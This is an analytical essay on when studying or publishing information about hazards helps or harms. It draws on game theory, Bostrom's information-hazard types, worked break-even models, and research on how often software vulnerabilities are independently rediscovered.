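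Their general theorem is therefore weak evidence that being observed does harm. Their simulations of the two manufacturers are more relevant. In these, the second firm sees the first firm's output through a noisy signal, and the amount of noise varies slightly. Depending on how noisy the signal was to begin with, slightly reducing the noise could help both firms, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense. So a small improvement in the signal may not be harmful, even in a game where perfect observation is.

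### An announcement that destroys insurance

Information can also do harm when everybody receives it. Suppose two neighbouring farmers have fields that suit different weather. One harvests 49 sacks of grain in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with, so an extra sack matters less the more she has.

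If they do nothing, each has an expected utility of (7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4. If they agree beforehand to pool their harvests, each gets 25 sacks whatever the weather, for a utility of 5. Now suppose that a forecaster announces the weather, free and with perfect accuracy, before they have agreed. The farmer who will harvest 49 sacks has no reason to give 24 away, so they make no agreement. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is therefore 4 again, the same as she would get from 16 sacks for certain. Each would give up as many as 9 of her 25 sacks to delay the forecast until they had signed.

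Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). People can insure one another against a loss only before they know who will bear it, because afterward the others have no reason to share it.

If only one farmer hears the forecast and her neighbour does not know she has heard it, she can agree to pool in her bad years and make an excuse in her good ones. Her expected utility rises to (7 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6, and her neighbour's falls to 3. If her neighbour knows she has heard it, he will realise that she offers to pool only when she is about to have the bad harvest, and he will refuse. Each then has an expected utility of 4 again. Hearing the forecast therefore raises her expected utility by 1 if she hears it secretly, but lowers it by 1 if her neighbour knows.

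Wheeler recounts that the economist George Akerlof found the same problem in the market for used cars. A dealer knows which of his cars are bad, and the customer knows that he knows. The customer may not buy at all, for fear of paying a good car's price for a bad one. Dealers responded by certifying their cars and backing them with warranties, which gave customers some of the dealers' knowledge. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also have solved the problem.

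The forecast only harms the farmers because they cannot use it to grow more grain. Suppose it gives the unlucky farmer time to plant something else and harvest 9 sacks instead of 1. Without insurance, each farmer can now expect (7 + 3) ÷ 2 = 5, the same as pooling gave them before. If the unlucky farmer can harvest more than 9, the farmers are better off with the announcement even though they lose their insurance. They would do better still by signing the insurance agreement before hearing the forecast. With a harvest of 9, they would then share 58 sacks and get 29 each.

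*The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) finds that when people compete for a prize by spending effort, public information can help or harm them, depending on how the cost of effort rises as they try harder.

### Public signals and coordination

People may also pay too much attention to an announcement because they know that everyone else has heard it. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin made this argument in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with central banks in mind. In their model, each of many people chooses a number. Each wants their number to be close to some unknown quantity, such as the true state of the economy, and also close to the average of the others' choices. Each person has a private signal of the unknown quantity, and everyone sees the same public signal.

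The public signal gives each person evidence about the economy and also helps her predict what the others will do, since they have seen it too. She therefore gives it more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the importance she places on matching the others. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium people give it a weight of α/(α + β(1 − *r*)), which is larger. Any error in the public signal then pushes everyone in the same direction.

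Morris and Shin judge the outcome for the group by how far people's choices are from the truth. They leave out the benefit of matching others because in their model one person's gain from it is another's loss. The table shows results for *r* = ¾. The error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it equals 1 without an announcement.

| Precision of the announcement, compared with one person's private signal | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Error |
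|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| One-half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A poor announcement makes people's choices worse than silence would, and a good one improves them, even though people rely too heavily on both.

Many readers took the model as an argument against openness at central banks. Lars Svensson (2006) replied in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He did not dispute the mathematics, which implies that making the public signal more precise does harm only if *r* is above ½ and the ratio α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). That expression never exceeds one-eighth, so the announcement would have to be less than one-eighth as precise as what each individual already knows. Svensson thought it unlikely that a central bank would know so much less than the people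 listening to it. He also found that an announcement is better than none whenever α/β is above 2*r* − 1. Since 2*r* − 1 is always less than 1, an announcement at least as precise as a private signal is always better than none.

Svensson's reply is convincing for central banks. It may be less so for the first report of an unfamiliar danger, which can come from a single laboratory with a small sample. Still, announcing that report would do harm only if it were much less reliable than what each listener already knew, and most people know very little about an unfamiliar danger. The case against announcing is weaker still if people benefit as a group from acting together, as when they all follow the same evacuation route.

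Coordination can also leave the best-informed person worse off than the others. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which two players decide whether to invest in something whose value is equally likely to be −1, a middling amount such as 0.75, or 2. A player who invests gets that value if the other also invests and 1 less if not. A player who stays out gets nothing. The first player knows the value. The second sees only a signal, which is "bad" when the value is −1, "good" when it is 2, and equally likely to be either when it is 0.75.

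In equilibrium the second player follows her signal, and the first invests unless the value is −1. They do equally well except when the value is 0.75. At that value the first player always invests, but half the time he invests alone and loses 0.25, so he averages 0.25. The second player invests only when the first is sure to join her, and she averages 0.375. The first player knows everything about the investment, but his partner's choice depends on a signal he cannot see. Awaya and Krishna compare two players, so their result does not mean he would gain by knowing less. A health agency with excellent data may still have a similar problem if it must act jointly with governments whose data are poor.

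### From games to hazards

In most of these models, nobody wants to do harm. Row switches to Top to protect himself, and the lucky farmer keeps her grain because she has no reason to give it away. Among hazards, the closest parallel is probably a government that sees another country studying a dangerous pathogen. That government may not know what the researchers have found, or whether the work is meant for defence, and may begin its own programme as a precaution. Both countries could end up less safe, as Row and Column do, even if neither meant to attack.

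Hirshleifer's argument applies with little change to hazards. Countries may be willing to promise to share vaccine with one another while none knows where an outbreak will strike. A study showing that some populations are much more vulnerable than others would give the safer countries a reason to withdraw. This is a reason to make the agreement before doing the study, but the study may still be worth doing without one if it helps the vulnerable countries protect themselves.

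The results are harder to apply to an adversary who only wants the defender to lose. If he gains exactly what she loses, the game is zero-sum, and her private information does not hurt her even if he knows she has it. In the radon example, the adversary made a high level more likely after he noticed the test. If he had only wanted to hurt the owner and could have done so without losing anything himself, he would have done it already, because a high level makes her worse off whether or not she tests. If he acts only after noticing the test, then the test must have changed what he wants or what he knows. He might have got the idea from the test or seen its result. The zero-sum theorems do not rule out this harm, because in such a game any information that helps him hurts her.

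Game theorists also usually assume that the players are rational and that the rules are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Row responds to Column's inquiry because he notices it and reasons correctly about what she will do next. A real adversary may not notice a study, or may misunderstand it, in which case the predicted harm will not occur. But the assumption of common knowledge also means that Row knows from the start every move open to either player and the resulting payoffs, whereas a real adversary may not know that a particular attack is possible until he sees someone investigating it.

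## The view that studying a hazard can help those who would create it

Good's theorem holds whatever the decision maker wants. Someone planning an attack also chooses better, on average, when he knows more, and if he meets the theorem's conditions, free information cannot leave him worse off. If he wants to do as much harm as possible, any improvement in his choices leaves everyone else worse off.

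In a zero-sum game, too, more information never harms the player who gets it, and *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) proves the same for teams. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) credits Pęski with the result that a player in such a game also does better when her opponent's information gets worse. When a defender and an adversary both learn of a finding, both become better informed, so these theorems do not settle whether the defender gains on balance. Writers who worry about information hazards can therefore accept Good's theorem and still ask which side will gain more from the information.

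### How an inquiry can help an adversary

Bostrom divides information hazards into more than two dozen types. The few that apply to inquiry can cause harm by spreading findings, shifting attention, or lowering barriers.

When findings spread, the adversary learns something he can use. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared weapons laboratory needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. A *template hazard* comes from an example that people can imitate, such as the way a firm organises its work. A published exercise in which a test team acts out an attack could be a template, because it would show how to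 divide up the work even if it left out the technical details.

Bostrom calls the risk that information will strengthen an enemy an *enemy hazard*, and his main example is military research. A country develops a weapon, its enemy steals the plans or works out the design from what it observes, and the country then faces that weapon in war. He suggests that the United States might be better off not pursuing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its enemies do.

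Research may still help a country that is behind, or a leader that can make discoveries faster than they leak. But Bostrom thinks leakage may grow with the leader's lead. Suppose a country can keep only its latest generation of weapons secret, so its rival is always one generation behind. If it introduces a new generation every ten years, it has a ten-year lead. Doubling its pace would keep it one generation ahead but cut the lead to five years, and after two decades both countries would have weapons two generations more advanced than they would otherwise have had. A leader in this position might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Bostrom offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence of how fast military secrets leak.

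An inquiry can also help an adversary who learns none of its findings. An *attention hazard* is the risk created by drawing notice to a dangerous possibility, even one already in the public record. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for one that suits him. If defenders talk mainly about viruses, he may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to him. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article on counterterrorism, similarly criticizes published risk assessments and analysts who think up creative attacks. It calls for self-restraint rather than legal limits on speech.

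A *signalling hazard* arises when an action reveals some hidden quality of the person who takes it. In Bostrom's example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots, for fear of looking like crackpots themselves, and so leave an important danger unstudied. A defender's precautions can also reveal where she is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows how vulnerable a site is and an attacker who sees how much she spends on protecting it. Spending more reduces the damage from an attack but may show him that the site is worth attacking. If an extra dollar protects a more vulnerable site no better than a less vulnerable one, she generally does best to spend the same amount however vulnerable the site is. If it protects the more vulnerable site better, she may do better to spend more there,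 even though he will notice. By the same reasoning, an agency that studied every plausible threat equally would not reveal which one worried it most, but much of its effort would go to threats that did not matter.

Research that makes a whole field more capable can also make it easier to create a hazard. Bostrom calls this a *development hazard* and distinguishes it from an enemy hazard because it does not depend on an existing rivalry. His example is DNA synthesis machines, which were becoming better and more widely available when the genomes of several deadly pathogens were already public. Someone building a biological weapon would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry, so research in these fields could help them even if no single paper were dangerous. The same research also produces better treatments.

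Secrecy is more useful against some of these than others. Withholding a finding may stop it from spreading, but it does not hide that an inquiry is under way. It also does little about a technique that the researchers have made cheap or the skills that their students take to other jobs.

Bostrom applies this worry to his own subject, existential risks, which threaten to extinguish intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its potential. He thinks studying them could do more harm than good, but cautiously answers that "one likes to believe" that investigating these risks, and most others, tends on balance to reduce them.

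He does not argue for this belief, though he later says in its favour that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that people may invest too little in information even after allowing for its hazards. He ends by sketching two policies without choosing between them. One is to decide more carefully which fields deserve support, with outside help because scholars tend to think well of their own fields. The other is to keep inquiry free and accept that it will sometimes do harm. Choosing between them for a particular hazard would require estimating how much an inquiry helps those who would create the hazard and how much it helps those who would prevent it.

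### An illustration with numbers

In a hypothetical case, an adversary who wants to do as much harm as possible can carry out only one attack. A familiar attack does 10 units of harm. A new one would do 100 if feasible and none if not, and both sides think there is a 5% chance that it is feasible. The new attack would therefore do 5 units of harm on average, so an adversary who knows only this uses the familiar one.

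He has a 50% chance of learning the truth unaided. If he learned it for certain, he would use the new attack when it was feasible and the familiar one when it was not. He would then do an average of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5 units of harm instead of 10. The truth is therefore worth 4.5 units to him, which is Good's theorem applied to his decision.

The defender can investigate at no cost. If she finds that the new attack is feasible, she can prepare for it and cut its harm from 100 to 70. The adversary always learns the truth if the inquiry is public, but still has only a 50% chance of learning it if the inquiry is secret.

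| | Average harm if the new attack is feasible (5%) | Harm if it is not (95%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inquiry | 55 | 10 | 12.25 |
| Public inquiry | 70 | 10 | 13.00 |
| Secret inquiry | 40 | 10 | 11.50 |

The public inquiry increases expected harm even though the defender learns something true and uses it well. In half the cases where the attack is feasible, the adversary would have missed it without the inquiry, and he now does 90 more units of harm. This adds 0.025 × 90 = 2.25 to the expected harm. The defender's preparations save 30 units whenever he uses the new attack, or 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average, which is less than the harm added.

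The secret inquiry reduces expected harm by 0.75 if it stays secret. Each percentage point of risk that the truth will leak adds 0.015 to the expected harm, so the inquiry is no better than none when that risk is 50%, and she should not investigate when it is higher.

This can happen even if the finding never leaks. Suppose the adversary notices the inquiry and looks into the new attack himself, raising his chance of learning the truth from 50% to 75%. Expected harm is then 12.25 again, and the defender has gained nothing by keeping her results secret.

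An inquiry can also mislead the attacker by drawing his attention to a new attack. If he tries it without finding out whether it works, he gives up a guaranteed 10 units of harm for an average of at most 5. This benefits the defender, provided that the inquiry's existence is not evidence that the attack is feasible. It often will be evidence, because people tend to study the attacks they find plausible.

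The result also depends on the adversary having dismissed the new attack. If both sides thought it had a 20% chance of being feasible, he would try it without knowing whether it would work, since 20 is more than 10. Expected harm would then be 24 with no inquiry, 22 with a public one and 18 with a secret one. The public inquiry is now worthwhile, even though a finding that the attack was impossible would save the adversary a wasted attempt. Because he would already be trying the most dangerous attack he could think of, the inquiry helps him less than it helps the defender prepare.

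### The break-even condition

To derive a more general rule, let *p* be the probability that somebody creates the hazard if the defender does not investigate, and *H* the harm it would do. Investigating raises the probability to *p* + *d* and lets her prevent a share *s* of the harm.

1. Without the inquiry, expected harm is *pH*.
2. With it, expected harm is (*p* + *d*)(1 − *s*)*H*.
3. The inquiry does net harm when (*p* + *d*)(1 − *s*) is greater than *p*.
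4. Dividing both sides by *p*(1 − *s*) and subtracting 1 gives *d*/*p* > *s*/(1 − *s*).

Leaving aside the cost of the inquiry itself, its value is negative when the proportional increase in the probability is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). If she can avert a tenth of the harm, she can tolerate an 11% increase in the probability; if she can avert half, a doubling; and if nine-tenths, a tenfold rise. Equivalently, she has to avert at least *d*/(*p* + *d*) of the harm, which is the share of the new probability that her inquiry created.

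In the invented case, the defender must count only the harm that the new attack adds to the 10 units the adversary would do anyway. The attack adds 90 units if she is unprepared and 60 if she is prepared, so *s* is one-third and she can tolerate a 50% increase in the attack's probability. A public inquiry raises that probability by 100%, from 2.5% to 5%, so it does more harm than good. If she had used the total harms of 100 and 70 instead, she would have calculated *s* as 30% and the limit as 43%, and might have rejected a worthwhile inquiry.

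A study must avert enough harm to offset the proportional increase it causes in the hazard's probability, so inquiry into unlikely hazards is easy to misjudge. Suppose a study adds one chance in a million that somebody will carry out an attack. If the attack already had a probability of 1%, the study is worthwhile as long as it averts more than about 0.01% of the harm. If the attack had only a one-in-a-million chance, the study must avert more than half. The probability *p* includes every way the hazard could come about, so if the hazard could also arise naturally or by accident, *p* is higher and an inquiry is easier to justify.

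The adversary's chance of discovering the attack by himself matters in the same way. Let *q* be that chance, and let *L* be the chance that he learns of the attack from the defender's inquiry if he would not have discovered it himself. The inquiry then raises his probability of knowing about the attack from *q* to *q* + (1 − *q*)*L*, a proportional increase of (1 − *q*)*L*/*q*. Setting this increase equal to *s*/(1 − *s*) gives the highest value of *L* at which she should still investigate. The table shows this value for the invented case, where an entry of 100% means that she could publish everything without adding to the expected harm.

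| Harm of the new attack once she has prepared | Share of the added harm averted | Adversary has a 10% chance of finding it himself | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | One-tenth | 1% | 11% | 100% |
| 70 | One-third | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| 55 | One-half | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | Nine-tenths | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An inquiry that the adversary is certain to learn from is worthwhile only if *q*, the probability that he would have found the attack anyway, and *s*, the share of the added harm that the defender can avert, add up to more than 1. A defender who can avert a third of the added harm should therefore investigate openly only if the adversary was more than two-thirds likely to find the attack anyway. If he would never have found it and nobody else would have caused the harm, she has nothing to prevent, and any chance of a leak makes the inquiry harmful.

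This strengthens Bostrom's point about leaders. A defender far ahead of her adversary is studying things he is unlikely to discover himself, so *q* is low and she can tolerate only a small chance of a leak. A larger lead means she has more to lose from a leak, and if Bostrom is right, it also makes a leak more likely.

The condition is only arithmetic, so people who disagree about the three quantities will disagree about the answer. It also gives no reason to avoid an inquiry for which *d* is zero. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends calling something a "potential information hazard" when it might cause harm but there is no specific reason to expect that it will. The post advises against calling all biological research an information hazard, for example. The same care would help here, because with a small enough *p*, someone could use an imaginary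 *d* to condemn almost any study.

### People whose goals only partly conflict

The adversary in the invented case wants exactly what the defender wants to prevent. Most people who might read a study have goals that partly agree with the investigator's. In *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, Tomasik (2013) works out when it is worth producing information that such people will also use.

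The argument starts with one person choosing between two acts. The value of new information to her is the probability that it will make her switch, multiplied by how much better she will then expect the new act to be. If a second person learns the same thing, he may switch too, so she has to add the probability that he will, multiplied by how much better or worse she considers his new act. Her own switches almost always raise the information's value to her, but his can lower it because he chooses what is best by his own values.

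Tomasik concludes that shared information is better for one person when she has more resources than the other, because her improved choices then have more effect than his. It is also better for her when he currently opposes her policy, and when learning more tends to bring their policies together.

Someone who is already working against her cannot easily do her more harm by changing his mind. Suppose they back opposite policies and each has an independent 10% chance of switching. There is a 9% chance that only she will switch, because she has learned that he was right, and a 9% chance that only he will. There is only a 1% chance that both will switch and end up opposed again. By the same reasoning, information can be dangerous when someone with different values happens to support her policy, because he may learn that he has been serving her goals instead of his own.

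An uninformed adversary is in much the same position. He ignores the new attack for his own reasons, but this is also what the defender wants, so if the inquiry makes him switch, he can only switch to something worse for her. When he already planned to try the new attack, as in the version where it had a 20% chance of being feasible, she had much less to fear from his learning more.

Tomasik also considers whether the two could strike a bargain. Suppose that a study would be worth $1,000 to her and $10,000 to him, but what he did with it would cost her $3,000. Without a bargain, she would not do the study, because she would lose $2,000. If he paid her $6,000 for the results, each would come out $4,000 ahead. This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome. Tomasik admits that charging for research findings is often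 impractical, and he would usually rely on goodwill instead. The bargain also fails if the study is worth only $3,000 to him and his use of it costs her $10,000, though Tomasik guesses that such cases are rarer.

No such bargain is possible with an adversary who gains exactly what the defender loses, because compensating her would take more than the information was worth to him. Tomasik was writing mainly about utilitarians who disagree over how to weigh suffering against happiness. He recommends that they share their research unless they have strong reason to think it harmful, since publishing brings them comments, readers and goodwill. This is sensible advice for scholars who disagree, but it does not apply to a study whose most interested reader may be planning an attack.

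An adversary whose goals differ only partly from the defender's can still complicate the break-even condition, because protecting one target may lead him to attack another. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) found that a defender sometimes prefers to leave a location more vulnerable even when she could reduce the risk there at no cost. Suppose an attack on a monument is worth 10 to the attacker and means a loss of 5 for the defender, while an attack on a waterworks is worth 8 to him and means a loss of 20 for her. If a free barrier made the monument worth only 6 to him, he would attack the waterworks, and she would lose 20 instead of 5. An inquiry that showed her how to protect the monument would therefore have value only if she didn't use it in this way. The share *s* has to reflect everything the adversary might do instead.

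### Estimating the quantities

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They assume the government already has the information, so they compare publishing it with keeping quiet. A defender who has not yet begun investigating must also consider not investigating at all. The two comparisons can give different results. In the invented case, publishing does 1.5 units more harm than keeping quiet, but only 0.75 units more than never investigating.

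In one of their models, the government knows of a weak point that terrorists may or may not know about. Publishing the information makes them more likely to know, but usually makes an attack less likely to succeed, because more people can help with the defence. If the terrorists always attack a weak point they know about, the same break-even condition applies. If they are 80% likely to know already and publication would make it certain, publishing raises the chance of an attack from 80% to 100%, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance that an attack succeeds by more than 20%. If they were only 10% likely to know, it would have to cut that chance by more than 90%.

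Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging what terrorists know by how easily anyone could observe the weakness. If the swabs used at airports missed a certain class of explosives, it would take a good deal of research to find out, so the government should keep such a flaw quiet. But anybody could see that trains carrying large amounts of dangerous chemicals ran within blocks of the US Capitol, so discussing them would teach terrorists little. To judge what the defender might gain, they recommend asking whether people could make the system more robust if they understood it better. This is more often true of a power grid, where engineers can add spare capacity, than of an aircraft that has to withstand a bomb on board.

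Their other model concerns general information, which helps both sides search for weak points that neither has found. The terrorists keep looking for a better target while it seems worthwhile, but the government is fixing weak points in the meantime, so the terrorists eventually stop and attack the best target they know. Releasing information speeds up both searches. It helps the government if its side is much better at using the information, and does harm only if the terrorists are much better at using it. Shapiro and Siegel consider the second case extremely unlikely, because a small underground group has few analysts and a whole society has many. Their argument is good when finding a weakness is most of the work of fixing it, but less persuasive when the fix takes years longer than the search.

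Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps an attacker only if he would not otherwise have got the knowledge and is able to use it. It most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An amateur may be unable to use a difficult finding, and a powerful state may be able to make the discovery itself.

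The break-even condition depends heavily on how capable the adversary already is. Suppose the only adversary is a state with a 95% chance of being able to carry out some attack without the published study and a 100% chance with it. Defenders would need to avert just over 5% of the harm for the study to be worthwhile. If the only adversary were instead a skilled private group whose chance rose from 10% to 90%, defenders would need to avert about 89%. Shevlane and Dafoe accordingly warn against considering only the most capable adversaries. Even if hostile governments already know what a study reveals, other adversaries may not.

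They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every team reasons this way, every team will publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a journal or a funder whose rule many teams will follow. But a single team that cannot influence the others may add very little to the danger by publishing, and in that case the excuse would be valid.

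Defenders need a remedy that works and a way to get it to the people at risk. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a researcher's discovery, published in 2003, of how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and somebody would have had to change every building's locks by hand. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so learning how to make one may do little for defence. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. In that case *s* is close to zero, and almost any increase in the probability is too much.

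Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing artificial intelligence research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They reasoned that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are harder to change than software. They set aside the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better oversight of research, so publishing a study could reduce security and still be worthwhile.

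In the invented case, the defender can cut the new attack's harm to 70 whether she works openly or in secret. In practice, publication may bring her help from other researchers or put pressure on companies that would rather not pay for protection, and this could reverse the result. If these effects cut the harm to 55, a public inquiry would be as good as no inquiry, and if they cut it to 40, it would be as good as a perfectly secret one. The case for openness therefore depends largely on how much better people defend themselves when everyone knows about the danger.

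## The view that open study of hazards protects more than it endangers

Supporters of open research think people protect themselves much better once a danger is public. Far more people want to prevent disasters than to cause them, so most people who read about a danger will want to guard against it. Nobody can repair a weakness without first finding it, and the most capable adversaries have often found it already. If careful people avoid a dangerous subject, only careless and hostile people will understand it.

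In terms of the break-even condition, people who hold this view think that the adversary was likely to find the danger anyway, and that the defender can avert much of the harm once she knows about it. Both claims are empirical, and whether they are true depends on the hazard. For example, outnumbering the adversary helps most when many people can contribute to the defence. Thousands of programmers can check software for mistakes, but if one person can release a virus, the people who read about it may be unable to do anything, however many they are.

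### What secrecy costs

Crawford and colleagues wrote their post for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They had noticed that the community's conversations about biological risks tended to turn into conversations about information hazards, even when the information was already public. They take those hazards seriously, but they think people overlook the harm of staying silent.

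One harm of secrecy is that nobody stops dangerous work. In 1972 a graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The virus caused tumours in small animals and made human cells in culture look like tumour cells. A scientist named Pollack raised the danger with the student's supervisor, Berg, and suggested a safer way to do the experiment. According to Crawford and colleagues, the researchers there had not fully thought through the danger until then. If the student had kept quiet about her work, nobody outside the laboratory could have pointed out the danger.

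Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people who are creating it. Suppose a company divides a laboratory project among several contractors and tells each only about its own step. Every step might look harmless, and no contractor would realise that together they were making something dangerous. Or suppose a researcher finds that a bacterium often escapes from sealed laboratories, and does not publish this for fear of helping a terrorist. Other laboratories may then work on it without adequate containment.

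Secrecy may put off newcomers too. A talented biology graduate who sees no discussion of the worst risks may conclude that nobody takes them seriously and choose another career. Attempts to suppress information can also backfire. Crawford and colleagues think that efforts to suppress the smallpox genome have probably made more people aware that it is public than would ever have come across it by searching.

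Many of these examples are invented, as the post makes clear, and the real ones are anecdotes. The 1972 case is the most persuasive, but it involved a conversation among scientists, not a publication, so it supports talking to colleagues about dangerous work more strongly than it supports telling everybody.

In a comment under the post, Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, disputed that fear of information hazards was usually the main reason for discretion. He wrote that biosecurity is a mature field with many politically sensitive questions, and that inexperienced people who discuss them clumsily in public can alienate the officials and scientists whose support they need. He had also found, in a fair few cases, that somebody was already trying an idea he or a colleague had come up with. If he is right, open discussion among inexperienced people brings fewer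 new defences than Crawford and colleagues hope, though it may still help some newcomers learn enough to contribute.

### Whether hunting for software flaws pays

Software offers better evidence than anecdotes, which cannot show how often an adversary would have found the same danger independently. Companies keep records of who reported which software flaw and when. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider manipulate a computer that runs the software. Many security researchers look for them so that the software's maker can release a repair, or patch, before an adversary finds them.

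In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla questioned whether this work does any good. A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw's existence to attackers, and at the time many computers remained unpatched for months. Publication therefore leads to attacks on those computers. If the finder says nothing, attacks will occur only if someone hostile finds the same flaw.

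To compare the two choices, Rescorla divided the damage into two parts. Let *S* be the damage from attacks while only an adversary and his associates know about the flaw, *P* the damage from attacks after it becomes public, and *q* the chance that an adversary will find the flaw himself.

1. If the finder publishes, the cost is *P*, since there is no secret period.
2. If she says nothing, an adversary finds the flaw with probability *q*. He exploits it secretly until somebody notices, and then it becomes public anyway. The expected cost is *q*(*S* + *P*).
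3. Publishing is therefore better only if *q*(*S* + *P*) is greater than *P*.

Suppose secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, and that both would follow if an adversary found the flaw. Publishing prevents the secret attacks but makes the public ones certain, so it is worthwhile only if an adversary was more than 80% likely to find the flaw. If users installed patches so quickly that public attacks cost only $250,000, the threshold would fall to 20%. This is the break-even condition for an inquiry that the adversary is certain to learn from, where the harm averted is the cost of the secret attacks.

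Rescorla could not observe *q* directly, so he looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, each discovery should make the next one harder, so the rate of discovery should fall as the program ages. If the number is practically unlimited, two people will hardly ever find the same flaw. If a program contained 1,000 flaws that were equally easy to find, and adversaries found ten during its lifetime, any particular flaw would have a 1% chance of being among them.

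He sorted flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in the rate of discovery only for 1999. Pooling all the data exaggerated the decline, but even then his highest estimate of its rate implied that half the flaws in a program would remain after about two and a half years. His data were also consistent with a supply of flaws that was not shrinking at all, in which case *q* would be close to zero and publishing would almost always do harm.

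Rescorla also considered the opposite extreme, in which an adversary is certain to find every flaw eventually. Even then, publishing now brings the public attacks forward, and most people would prefer to suffer the same damage later. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if the secret attacks would add at least 12% to the damage at a discount rate of 3% a year, or about 52% at a rate of 12%. He doubted that they would add even 10%, because he expected victims to notice any large number of attacks. He also cited an estimate that a flaw typically leaks about a month after its discovery.

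Rescorla admitted that his data were in bad shape, and he did not claim to have shown that hunting for flaws was a mistake. He suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into responding to attacks. He also recommended faster patching, which would make publication safer. He left out any pressure that publicity puts on companies to write better software, because he knew of no good evidence for it.

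### How often people find the same flaw

When Rescorla's paper came out, a reader on a mailing list objected that, in his long experience, other people were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

The next year, Ozment tried to answer it in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Microsoft's security bulletins often credit the people who reported a flaw. Ozment looked for bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one person, then checked the finders' reports and emails to confirm that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders.

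This is probably an underestimate. Once Microsoft had published a patch, people had little reason to report the flaw again, so Ozment could count only rediscoveries made while the company was working on the repair. Microsoft also may not have credited everyone who rediscovered a flaw.

He also used cleaner data from one version of OpenBSD, a free operating system, to re-examine whether hunters were using up the supply. Two statistical models in which the supply was shrinking fitted the data, though he acknowledged that other models might fit as well. His later work with more data found that the supply began shrinking later and shrank more slowly than he had first estimated, but that the rate of reports was still falling.

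Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all severe, and found that 12.7% had been found independently more than once. Their first version gave a higher figure, which the technology news site CyberScoop reported as 15–20% a year. Some duplicates in that version were repeated reports from one person or from Google's automated testing software. Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and removed these, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

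Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits for their RAND report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw with no public patch. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year.

The table compares these rates. Its last column assumes that *q* equals the measured rate and uses Rescorla's condition to show how damaging the secret attacks would have to be, relative to the public ones, for publishing to be worthwhile.

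| Flaws | Share that someone else also found | Secret attacks must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Private stockpile, within a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 17 times as much |
| Microsoft, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | 7.7% | 12 times as much |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% | 8 times as much |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 14% | 6 times as much |
| Android phones (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 4 times as much |

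Ozment was right that his result conclusively disproved the assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore. But the table shows that a rate of 8%, or even 22%, does not by itself make publication worthwhile. On these rates alone, Rescorla's conclusion would often hold, even though his estimate of *q* was too low.

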